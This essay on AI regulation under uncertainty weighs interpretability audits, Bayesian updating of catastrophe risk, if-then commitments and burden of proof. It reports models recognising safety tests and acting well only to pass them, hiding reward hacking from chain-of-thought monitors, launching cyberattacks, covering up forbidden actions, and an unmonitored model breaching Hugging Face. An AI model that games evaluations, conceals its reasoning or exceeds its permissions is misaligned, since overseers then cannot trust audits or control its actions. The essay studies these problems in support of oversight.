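A policy can look robust because its supporters have not tested it in the scenario where it fails. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that resilience would give countries and companies an advantage in four possible futures, ranging from one where occasional AI accidents barely reduce large benefits to one where the damage greatly exceeds the benefits. Jackson concentrates on these intermediate futures because much of the debate is about extremes, but even the worst of them stops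 short of human extinction or global destruction. The argument therefore supports resilience over a wide range of futures, but not in the one that most worries supporters of restriction.

The three-policy example shows how much the missing state can matter. Suppose the government chooses Permit and adds a resilience programme that costs 20 in every state and prevents damage of 120 in the Harmful state and *x* in the Catastrophic state.

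| Policy | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit with resilience | 380 | 150 | *x* − 1020 |
| Gate | 320 | 150 | −300 |

Without the Catastrophic column, Permit with resilience dominates Gate, because it does equally well in the Harmful state and better in the Benign one. With the column included, the comparison depends on *x*. If preparation is useless in a catastrophe, *x* is zero. Permit with resilience then has the higher expected value only when the probability of the Catastrophic state, *p*, is below about 6.2%, assuming the Harmful state still has a probability of 20%. That is barely above the 5.6% threshold for Permit alone. If *x* is 500, the threshold rises to about 17%. If *x* is 720 or more, Permit with resilience dominates Gate across all three states.

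Supporters of a ban can also leave out a state. If foreign open-weight models brought the danger in despite the ban, raising Halt's loss in the Catastrophic state from 100 to 300 or more, Gate would dominate Halt. People who want to confine advanced AI to a few companies also need to consider a future in which those companies, or a government that controls them, abuse the power it gives them.

A government can also add resilience to Gate. The programme might then prevent less damage, because Gate's tests and safeguards would already have prevented some of it. If the programme still cost 20 but prevented only 50 in the Harmful state and 200 in the Catastrophic state, it would raise Gate's expected value whenever *p* was above 5%. On these numbers, anyone who thinks a catastrophe likely enough to prefer Gate to Permit alone should want the resilience programme too.

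## What interpretability findings can show about AI safety

Gate is worthwhile only if the tests can tell dangerous AI systems from safe ones. Most tests measure behaviour, and a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently after release. Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, so it might reveal a danger that doesn't show in the behaviour.

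### Probes, features and interventions

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These contain information about the text and the answer the model is producing, but people cannot read them directly. Researchers use three main kinds of method to interpret them.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record the activations for many harmful and harmless requests, and a computer finds the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation from a new request by its weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the probe flags the request as harmful.

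Probes only find properties that researchers thought to look for. Decomposition methods can turn up unexpected ones. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ *a*₁ × feature₁ + *a*₂ × feature₂ + …,

where each *a* is the strength of one feature and almost all of them are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* explains that they also look for circuits, which combine features into algorithms.

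In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. For example, if one pattern of activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, deleting that pattern should make the model comply. When researchers add or subtract a pattern to change behaviour in a chosen way, they call it steering.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
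|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about the property | The information may be in another layer, or in a form the probe cannot detect |
| Decomposition | A recognisable pattern is present, though its label may be wrong | The dictionary may lack a feature for the concept |
| Intervention | Changing the pattern changes the behaviour in the cases tested | The model may have another way to produce the behaviour |

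A positive result from a probe can mislead because a model may represent information that does not affect what it does. For example, a probe for deception might respond to a detective story that the model is summarising honestly. Changing the model's internals can help to show whether the information affects its behaviour, but a result of no change is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists "self-repair", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers remove, as one of the obstacles.

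### Hidden goals and unspoken awareness of tests

The easiest way to check an auditing method is to try it on a model with a known secret. In a 2025 experiment that Google DeepMind describes, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. This is good evidence that auditors can use a model's internal activity to find a planted goal, but weaker evidence that they would find one that had developed by accident.

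*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method, which describes activations in ordinary language. Two copies of a model are trained together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

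Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic also used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without saying so.

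The descriptions can be wrong because training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful explanations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of such methods, warns that the model writing the descriptions can invent the thoughts it reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Unchecked descriptions are better treated as leads to investigate than as proof.

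An earlier audit shows how much a model's awareness of being tested can distort the result. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a pattern for test awareness in the model's activations. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

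The audit shows that the original 0% was not good evidence of safety, and a regulator who saw only that figure could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because subtracting the pattern removed only part of the awareness, and changing activations can have side effects that researchers mistake for the model's usual behaviour.

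Investigators also use internal evidence after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate such incidents, including one during a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute. The key question is often which parts of the situation led the model to act as it did. Investigators know that something went wrong and where in the record to look, which gives them an advantage over auditors who examine a model before release.

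### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

For several years, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make models broadly understandable. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They wanted to detect these requests even when users tried to disguise them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

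The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested whether they worked on unfamiliar data with another 3,850. The test examples came from different sources and included two jailbreaks absent from the training data. To make the task harder, the team added harmless requests that contained harmful text. For example, a training request might ask how many words were in a dangerous instruction, and a test request might ask the model to repeat one in capital letters.

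Smith and colleagues compared linear probes on the full activations with probes that could use only the features from a sparse autoencoder. They had expected the restricted probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. The results went the other way:

- Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data.
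- Probes that used a single feature could not even fit the training data.
- Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on unfamiliar data when the team gave them the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the originals. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information the task required. An auditor who searched its features might therefore miss signs of danger that were present in the model.

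Sparse autoencoders did help the team find faults in its data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect formatting instead of harmful content. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, found that simpler methods could detect similar faults. It also found no way to consistently improve results by adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods.

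These findings count against one tool, not interpretability in general, because the linear probes that performed better also read the model's internal activity. The probes give developers a way to watch for misuse that takes little compute. But a probe that detects a user's harmful request does not show whether the model itself has harmful goals. Researchers would need many reliable examples of models with such goals to build a probe for them in the same way.

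### Why two laboratories changed direction

After these results, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a neural network works and now looked for partial understanding that would solve practical safety problems. It judged each project by its results on a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the problem researchers ultimately care about.

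Google DeepMind gave disappointing progress as one reason, and said that most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and systems that act over many steps. The team did not rule out that the more ambitious approach would work with more time. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was more pessimistic in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he saw no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability.

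Anthropic has made a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the company's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully, but over the previous year had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic research. Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to a growing need for interpretability in current safety work, so it should not be read only as an admission of failure.

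Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, is more optimistic about the field. It points to the circuits and regular patterns that researchers have already found in language and image models. Its *Intentional Design* compares current training to steering a bus by a fogged-up mirror. The company hopes to use interpretability to guide what a model learns during training.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, gives another reason for hope. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. Complete access does make experiments easier, but it does not guarantee an explanation simple enough for people to use, and many sceptics doubt there is one.

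Even if the optimists are right about the next decade, a regulator making a release decision this year has to rely on tools that already work. The partial methods that both laboratories now favour are better suited to finding particular problems than to showing that a model has none.

### When written reasoning stops being a warning sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Reading it is much easier than interpreting activations. But the text is also model output, and it may leave out part of the process that led to the answer.

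Google published an example in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for reward hacking in a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. In reward hacking, a model takes shortcuts to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

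Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and did not mention about 11 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and did not mention about 46. This calculation is rough because Google measured signs of shortcuts in the solutions. Still, a developer who tracked only the language of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, which supports the view that the pressure caused the change. The affected run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

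OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *CoT Monitoring* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). Mild pressure on the reasoning made AI agents more capable and better aligned, but under too much pressure they hid their intentions and kept exploiting flaws in the tasks. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether training makes reasoning harder to monitor. Developers therefore cannot assume that such pressure always makes the reasoning useless for monitoring, but it may be difficult to tell when it has.

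Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.

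Google's result concerns written reasoning, so it does not show that probes of internal activity fail in the same way. But it gives developers a reason to be careful about training models with probes, which Goodfire's approach might require. If they reward a model for scoring well on a probe, the model might learn to do so while keeping the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect. They could reduce this risk by keeping some probes out of training and using them only for checks.

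### What a clean result leaves open

When auditors examine a new model with the best available methods and find no sign of danger, the reassurance this offers depends on the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that a safety test passes. To estimate the miss rate, researchers have to run the test on models they know to be dangerous and count how many it fails to catch.

Small trials can't rule out a high miss rate. If a method caught all of 10 dangerous models, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because a method with that miss rate would catch all 10 about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate was below 1%, researchers would have to test about 300 dangerous models without missing any.

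Even 300 successes would not be enough if the test models were unlike the dangerous models that regulators will face. Researchers usually create test models by training them to pursue a chosen goal, which may be easier to find than one that emerges unplanned over a long period of training. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly states that it should lie. The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss strategic deception.

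A method that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. Smith and colleagues showed that their linear probes could handle unfamiliar jailbreaks, but only in the model the probes were trained on. A new model represents information differently, so developers would have to retrain and recheck the probe. The 0% result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how an established test can lose its value when a new model is better at recognising it.

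Finding no danger in a model is evidence of safety only if the method would probably have found a danger that was there. That probability depends on the tools as well as the model. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved way to read the concepts that a model uses in the middle of its reasoning. The earlier version averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version filters out much of this noise and reveals the relevant concepts more reliably. Auditors who found nothing with the earlier version would have good reason to repeat the audit with the new one.

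Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less evidence than certifying that it is not. To show that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, auditors need one well-confirmed example. They can confirm it by looking for the same goal with a different method, checking whether changing the relevant activations changes the behaviour, and trying to reproduce the behaviour with the activations left unchanged. These checks can also reveal a false alarm.

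To certify that a model has no such goal, auditors would have to rule out every form the goal might take and every situation that might trigger it after release. A few clean results are not enough to do this, especially if the methods all miss the same things. Even a perfect audit of a model's goals would not rule out misuse, because a model without harmful goals can still help a criminal.

A government that chose Gate could therefore block a release because of one well-confirmed finding. An interpretability audit that found nothing would be a much weaker reason to approve a release. It could still add some support for approval if the developer had also tested the model's behaviour, limited what the model could do and arranged to monitor it after release.

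## How new evidence should change the choice under each method

A clean interpretability audit is weak evidence that an AI system is safe, but it can still change a close decision. One such audit might move a government that uses expected value from Gate to Permit, but a government that uses maximin would keep Gate even after a hundred, unless they ruled out a catastrophe altogether.

### Updating on a pass or a failure

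Suppose the government gives the Benign state a probability of 70%, the Harmful state 20% and the Catastrophic state 10%. Gate then has the highest expected value, 224, compared with 190 for Permit. Before the government decides, auditors examine the new system's internal workings for signs of catastrophic danger. In the Benign and Harmful states, the system passes 90% of the time and triggers a false alarm the other 10%. In the Catastrophic state, it passes only if the auditors miss the danger, so its chance of passing is the miss rate.

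Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise a probability in response to evidence. With a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule is

*P*(Catastrophic | pass) = *P*(Catastrophic) × *P*(pass | Catastrophic) / *P*(pass).

If the miss rate is 40%, there is a 4% chance that the state is Catastrophic and the system passes anyway (10% × 40%). There is an 81% chance that the state is Benign or Harmful and the system passes (90% × 90%). The total chance of a pass is therefore 85%. A pass cuts *p*, the probability of the Catastrophic state, from 10% to about 4.7% (4/85), and raises the probability of the Benign state to 74.1% and of the Harmful state to 21.2%.

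| Result | Chance of result | *p* afterwards | Permit | Gate | Halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No test | – | 10% | 190 | 224 | −10 |
| Pass, 40% miss rate | 85% | 4.7% | 260 | 255 | −5 |
| Failure, 40% miss rate | 15% | 40% | −207 | 49 | −40 |
| Pass, 70% miss rate | 88% | 8.0% | 217 | 236 | −8 |
| Failure, 70% miss rate | 12% | 25% | −8 | 137 | −25 |

With a 40% miss rate, a pass moves the choice to Permit. With a 70% miss rate, it leaves the choice at Gate. To find the miss rate at which the two policies tie, compare them state by state. Permit is 80 better than Gate in the Benign state, 100 worse in the Harmful state and 700 worse in the Catastrophic state. Weighting each difference by the chance that the state occurs and the system passes gives

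80(0.63) − 100(0.18) − 700(0.1*m*) = 32.4 − 70*m*,

where *m* is the miss rate. This is zero when *m* is about 46%, so a pass justifies Permit only if the auditors catch more than about 54% of catastrophic systems.

A failed audit changes the odds much more than a pass does. With a 40% miss rate, a failure multiplies the odds of the Catastrophic state by six, because a dangerous system fails 60% of the time and a safer one only 10%. A pass divides the odds by 2.25. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) notes that, under Bayes' rule, one result of a test can lower a probability only if the opposite result would raise it. A developer who dismisses every failed audit as a false alarm therefore cannot treat a pass as reassurance.

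### What the test is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. If the test has a 40% miss rate, the government would choose Permit after a pass and Gate after a failure. This plan has an expected value of 0.85 × 260 + 0.15 × 49.3 = 228.4, compared with 224 for choosing Gate without a test. The test is therefore worth 4.4 units, and the government should not commission it if the expense and delay would outweigh that gain. With a 70% miss rate, the government would choose Gate whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it.

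Below the break-even miss rate of about 46%, the test is worth 32.4 − 70*m*, so each 10-point cut in the miss rate adds 7 units. A cut that leaves the rate above break-even adds nothing by itself. Lowering it from 70% to 50%, for example, would be real scientific progress, but the government would still have no use for the test. Even a test that never missed would be worth only 32.4 units, because it would still raise false alarms and could not tell the Benign state from the Harmful one. Knowing the true state for certain would be worth 76 units.

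The value of a test also depends on what the government believed beforehand. At a prior probability of 10%, all the value comes from passes, because the government would choose Gate after a failure or without a test. A minister who starts at 2%, close to the sceptics' side of the debate, would choose Permit without a test, so the value comes from failures. Failing a test with a 40% miss rate raises *p* to 10.9% and moves the minister's choice to Gate, which makes the test worth about 4.2 units.

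These two ministers would choose different policies without the test, but with it both would choose Permit after a pass and Gate after a failure. After a failure, one would still put the probability at 40% and the other at 10.9%. A test can therefore settle a dispute about policy without settling the dispute about risk. It would not bring everyone to agree on policy, because someone who starts at 20% would still choose Gate after a pass.

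### Rules that leave out probabilities

A pass doesn't change the maximin choice. The Catastrophic state is less likely but still possible, and Halt still has the least bad outcome in it. The minimax regret choice is also still Gate, because neither the possible states nor the outcomes have changed.

Evidence can change the maximin choice by ruling out a state. If researchers could rule out the Catastrophic state, the worst remaining outcomes would be 50 for Permit, 150 for Gate and 0 for Halt, so the maximin choice would switch from Halt to Gate. The minimax regret choice would still be Gate, whose largest regret would be 80, compared with 100 for Permit. The kind of audit described here could not rule out the Catastrophic state, because any miss rate above zero leaves some chance that a system that passed is catastrophic.

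Evidence can also change the outcomes. Better interpretability tools would strengthen Gate's own tests and might reduce Gate's loss in the Catastrophic state. If that loss fell from 300 to less than 100, maximin would choose Gate over Halt. A research result can therefore matter to a user of maximin even if it reveals nothing about a particular system. Proof that the tool works would matter more to that user than a clean result obtained with it.

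Maximin reacts to test results if the government applies it to expected values over a range of probabilities. Suppose the range runs from 0.12% to 20%, the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned experts. With a 40% miss rate, a pass changes the range to roughly 0.05% to 10%, and Gate still has the highest minimum expected value. A failure changes it to roughly 0.7% to 60%, and Halt's minimum (−60) is then slightly higher than Gate's (−69). This government would tighten its policy after a failure but not loosen it after a pass.

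### Robustness after the test

In info-gap theory, a test result changes the best estimate from which the analyst measures errors. Suppose the estimate of *p* starts at 10%, the government requires an expected value of at least 100, and the probability of the Harmful state is fixed at 20% so that only *p* is uncertain. Permit meets the requirement if the estimate is off by no more than 6.4 percentage points, and Gate meets it if the estimate is off by no more than 20.0. After a pass on a test with a 40% miss rate, the estimate falls to 4.7%, and these margins rise to 11.7 and 25.3 points.

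Both policies gain 5.3 points, so Gate keeps its lead. In this one-number model, a new estimate cannot change the ranking if the requirement stays fixed and at least one policy still meets it. A failure raises the estimate to 40%, at which no policy reaches 100, so the ministers would have to accept a lower requirement or look for a better policy. If they responded to a pass by raising the requirement above 251, Permit would become the more robust choice, but only because the requirement had changed.

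RDM analysts can respond to evidence in more ways. They start by using data and theory to limit their assumptions. In the study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, the analysts could set the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million, but could only narrow the effect of energy costs on economic growth to between 0 and 0.1. New evidence can narrow such a range further and so remove futures from the analysis.

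The 24 futures for Permit, Gate and Halt combine six values of *p* with four possible losses under Gate. If research on safeguards showed that the loss would be at most 300, twelve futures would remain, and Gate would reach an expected value of 100 in nine of them and Permit in four. If research instead showed that the loss would be at least 600, Gate would reach 100 in five of the remaining twelve and Permit again in four. Evidence about the safeguards could therefore almost eliminate Gate's lead over Permit, even if the probability of a catastrophe remained just as uncertain.

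Evidence can add futures too. After analysts identify a promising policy, they search a wider range of futures for cases where it fails, and revise the policy or the set of futures if they find any. The discovery that models can recognise tests is a reason to add futures in which dangerous systems pass them more often than safe ones do. A result can also meet a signpost, the condition for moving an adaptive plan to its next stage.

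### When evidence widens a range

People who use precise probabilities never have a reason to avoid free evidence before making a decision. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) summarises the theorem. At worst, they can ignore what they learn, as the government ignores the test with a 70% miss rate.

The theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities, where a person holds a range instead of a single number, because learning something can widen the range whatever the result. This is called dilation. Gong and Meng give the example of two patients in a clinical trial, Oreta and Tang. One will receive treatment I and the other treatment II, with equal chances. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is exactly one half, because their situations are the same. Then the doctors announce that Tang will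 get treatment I. Nobody knows which treatment is better, so the probability could now be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if Tang had got treatment II.

Suppose someone can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if Oreta improves more. Before the announcement, the ticket is worth $50, so buying it brings an expected gain of $10. After the announcement, a buyer who judges each option by its lowest expected value would refuse, because the ticket's expected value could be as low as zero. Since the buyer would refuse whichever treatment Tang got, they would pay up to $10 not to hear the announcement. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for plausible decision rules of this kind. They prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that oblige them to. A buyer who could commit to the purchase beforehand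 would lose nothing by hearing the announcement.

Dilation can affect AI audits when nobody knows the miss rate. Suppose the government is sure that *p* is 10% but knows only that the miss rate is between 20% and 95%. The range extends above 90%, the rate at which safe systems pass, because a dangerous system may have learned to look safer than a safe one. After a pass, *p* could be anywhere from 2.4% to 10.5%, and after a failure, anywhere from 5.3% to 47.1%. Both ranges contain the original 10%, so the government ends up less certain either way.

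Gong and Meng trace such results to not knowing how two things are related, such as how well each treatment works for the patients, or how often dangerous systems pass the audit (the miss rate). If the government could establish that the miss rate was below 90%, a pass would always lower *p*. Measuring the miss rate may therefore be more useful than auditing another system.

A related problem is belief inertia, which *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists alongside dilation as a known difficulty with sets of probabilities. The usual updating method applies Bayes' rule to each probability in the set and takes the lowest and highest results as the new range. If a government insists that *p* could be anything from 0% to 100%, the range will still be 0% to 100% after any fallible test, because Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0% and 100% unchanged. Gong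 and Meng show that nobody can learn by this method without some prior information, however strong the data. They also examine alternative updating rules, but the same result can narrow a range under one of these rules and widen it under another. Officials who refuse to give even rough bounds on a risk will therefore find it very hard to learn about it.

### When more of the same data does not help

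By catching just five out of five dangerous models, auditors could be 95% confident that their miss rate was below the 46% break-even point, but only if those models resembled the ones they will face.

Economists call a difficulty like this an identification problem, meaning one that does not shrink as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski give the example of American election polls, in which commonly fewer than 2% of the people contacted respond. If 2% respond and 60% of those favour a candidate, support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%, unless the pollster assumes something about the people who did not answer. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

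Auditors face the same problem because they mostly measure miss rates on models in which researchers have planted a dangerous goal. Suppose auditors miss 10% of these models, and half of the dangerous systems a regulator will meet are like them. The other half developed their goals without anyone planting them, and nobody knows how often auditors would miss those. The overall miss rate is then between 5%, if auditors would catch all of the second group, and 55%, if they would catch none. The break-even point lies inside that range. Testing a thousand more models with planted goals would make the 10% estimate more precise but leave the range almost unchanged.

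According to Dominitz and Manski, only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow such a range. Investigators could get different data by running the audit, without hints, on systems that had already misbehaved after release. Alternatively, the government could assume that the miss rate for unplanned goals is at most 30 percentage points higher than for planted ones. The overall rate would then be at most 25%, and a pass would justify Permit. But the policy would depend on the 30-point limit, which someone would have to defend. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

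If each audit of the same system had an independent 40% chance of missing the danger, passing a second audit would cut *p* from 4.7% to about 2.1%. But if the method has a blind spot and gives the same answer every time, repeating it would leave *p* at 4.7%. An audit with a different method is more likely to help, as long as it doesn't share the blind spot.

### A fault or a protection?

Someone who favours expected value can argue that maximin's insensitivity to new evidence is a serious fault. Suppose researchers developed a test with a miss rate of only 1% and showed that it worked on every kind of dangerous system. A pass would reduce *p* from 10% to about 0.12%, and Permit's expected value would be 321. A government using maximin would still choose Halt, whose expected value would be about zero. It would also have no reason to pay for this test, or for any other that left some uncertainty.

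A defender can answer that governments rarely know how good their tests are. Suppose the government believes the miss rate is 40% when it is really 70%. It moves to Permit after a pass, although Gate would be better. A rule that ignores passes avoids this mistake, which loses the government 16.6 units, averaged over passes and failures. That is nearly four times the 4.4 units it would have gained if the miss rate had been 40%. If 40% and 70% were the only possibilities, the government would need to be at least 79% confident in the lower figure before relaxing its policy.

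However, expected value can also avoid false reassurance. The advantage of Permit over Gate falls steadily as the miss rate rises, so a government can use the average of the miss rates it considers possible. If it gives 40% and 70% equal weight, the average is 55% and the government stays with Gate. So the danger of false reassurance is a reason to be honest about the miss rate, but it doesn't show that probabilities are useless.

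The defender's best reply is that a developer whose product is waiting for approval has an interest in arguing that the miss rate is 40%, and officials under pressure may accept the lower figure. If the policy does not depend on the figure, neither side gains by arguing about it. Under minimax regret, this protection sacrifices little expected value while tests are poor. Staying with Gate forgoes 4.4 units on average when the miss rate is 40%, but nearly 32 when it is 1%. Under maximin, the loss is large from the start, because Halt's expected value is −10 and the government could have had 228.4.

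Insensitivity to new evidence also means that real warnings don't change the choice. A government that uses minimax regret would keep Gate even if a series of failed audits raised *p* to 90%, when Halt would have a much higher expected value. Ignoring a weak test is reasonable under any method, but a rule that ignores strong tests is much harder to justify because it would waste the research that governments need most.

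### If-then commitments

A government or developer can limit arguments over test results by deciding beforehand how it will respond to them. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and will delay release if needed. The paper presents them as a way to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared without slowing the technology more than necessary.

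OpenAI used a commitment of this kind in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for any model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, the Critical level includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help.

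On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. By 1 September it had the evidence, which *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

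The trigger worked, in that a doubtful result led to burdensome action within a day. The required response was less definite than the trigger, since OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. OpenAI could also change the rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, which it thought no longer fitted its systems. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a different and unreleased one, because it had underestimated what that model could do. No threshold would have closed this gap, because a safeguard that depends on a capability assessment fails when the assessment is too low.

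Anthropic published its first if-then policy in 2023 and found it harder than expected to tell whether the "if" conditions had been met. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models knew enough biology to do well on most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

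Requiring a drastic response to a finding can also discourage a company from reporting it honestly. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic revised the policy partly because crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, and Williams and Freund worry that this makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mengesha points out that false alarms, which are more likely when the trigger is set too low, damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

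In the worked example, a government could write an if-then rule before the audit begins. It would choose Permit if the system passed a test with a demonstrated miss rate below 46%, and Gate otherwise. Officials would have to agree on how to measure the miss rate before anyone knew which method would favour the developer.

The rule should also fix the number of attempts. Suppose a developer may take the audit up to three times and needs to pass only once. If the attempts are independent and the miss rate is 40%, a dangerous system has a 78% chance of passing at least once, and a safer one will almost certainly pass. A pass would then reduce *p* only to 8.0%, so the government should stay with Gate.

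## Who bears the burden of proof

Evidence about AI systems is often inconclusive, so a government needs a rule for cases in which neither side has proved its point. The phrase "burden of proof" covers three questions: who must produce the evidence, how strong it has to be, and which policy applies if it falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant is acquitted if it fails. With a new medicine, the manufacturer must produce evidence that satisfies a regulator, and the medicine stays off the market until then.

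A law can require one party to produce evidence and still resolve doubt in that party's favour. For example, it might make AI developers test their systems and publish the results, yet allow release whatever the results show.

The effect of a burden of proof also depends on what evidence anyone can obtain. Auditors cannot show that a model is free of every dangerous goal, so a law that demanded such proof before release would amount to Halt. A law that required the government to prove danger but gave it no access to developers' models would come close to Permit.

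### What the two errors cost

A government can restrict a safe system or release a dangerous one. The more harmful the second error is compared with the first, the less evidence of danger the government should need before it acts. If there are only two states, safe and dangerous, expected value favours restriction when the probability of danger exceeds

*C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ᵈ),

where *C*ₛ is the cost of restricting a safe system and *C*ᵈ is the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, much like the "balance of probabilities" in an English civil court. If releasing a dangerous system is 19 times as costly, the threshold is 5%.

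In the worked example, Gate's outcome is 80 worse than Permit's in the Benign state and 700 better in the Catastrophic state. With only those two states, the threshold probability of Catastrophic for choosing Gate would be 80/780, or about 10%. Gate also does better in the Harmful state, which lowers the threshold to the 5.6% calculated earlier. A developer who wants Permit instead of Gate must therefore make the government at least 94.4% confident that the state is not Catastrophic. A developer who wants Gate instead of Halt needs to make it only 45% confident. The standard for moving from Gate to Permit is higher because Gate is only slightly worse than Permit when the system is safe.

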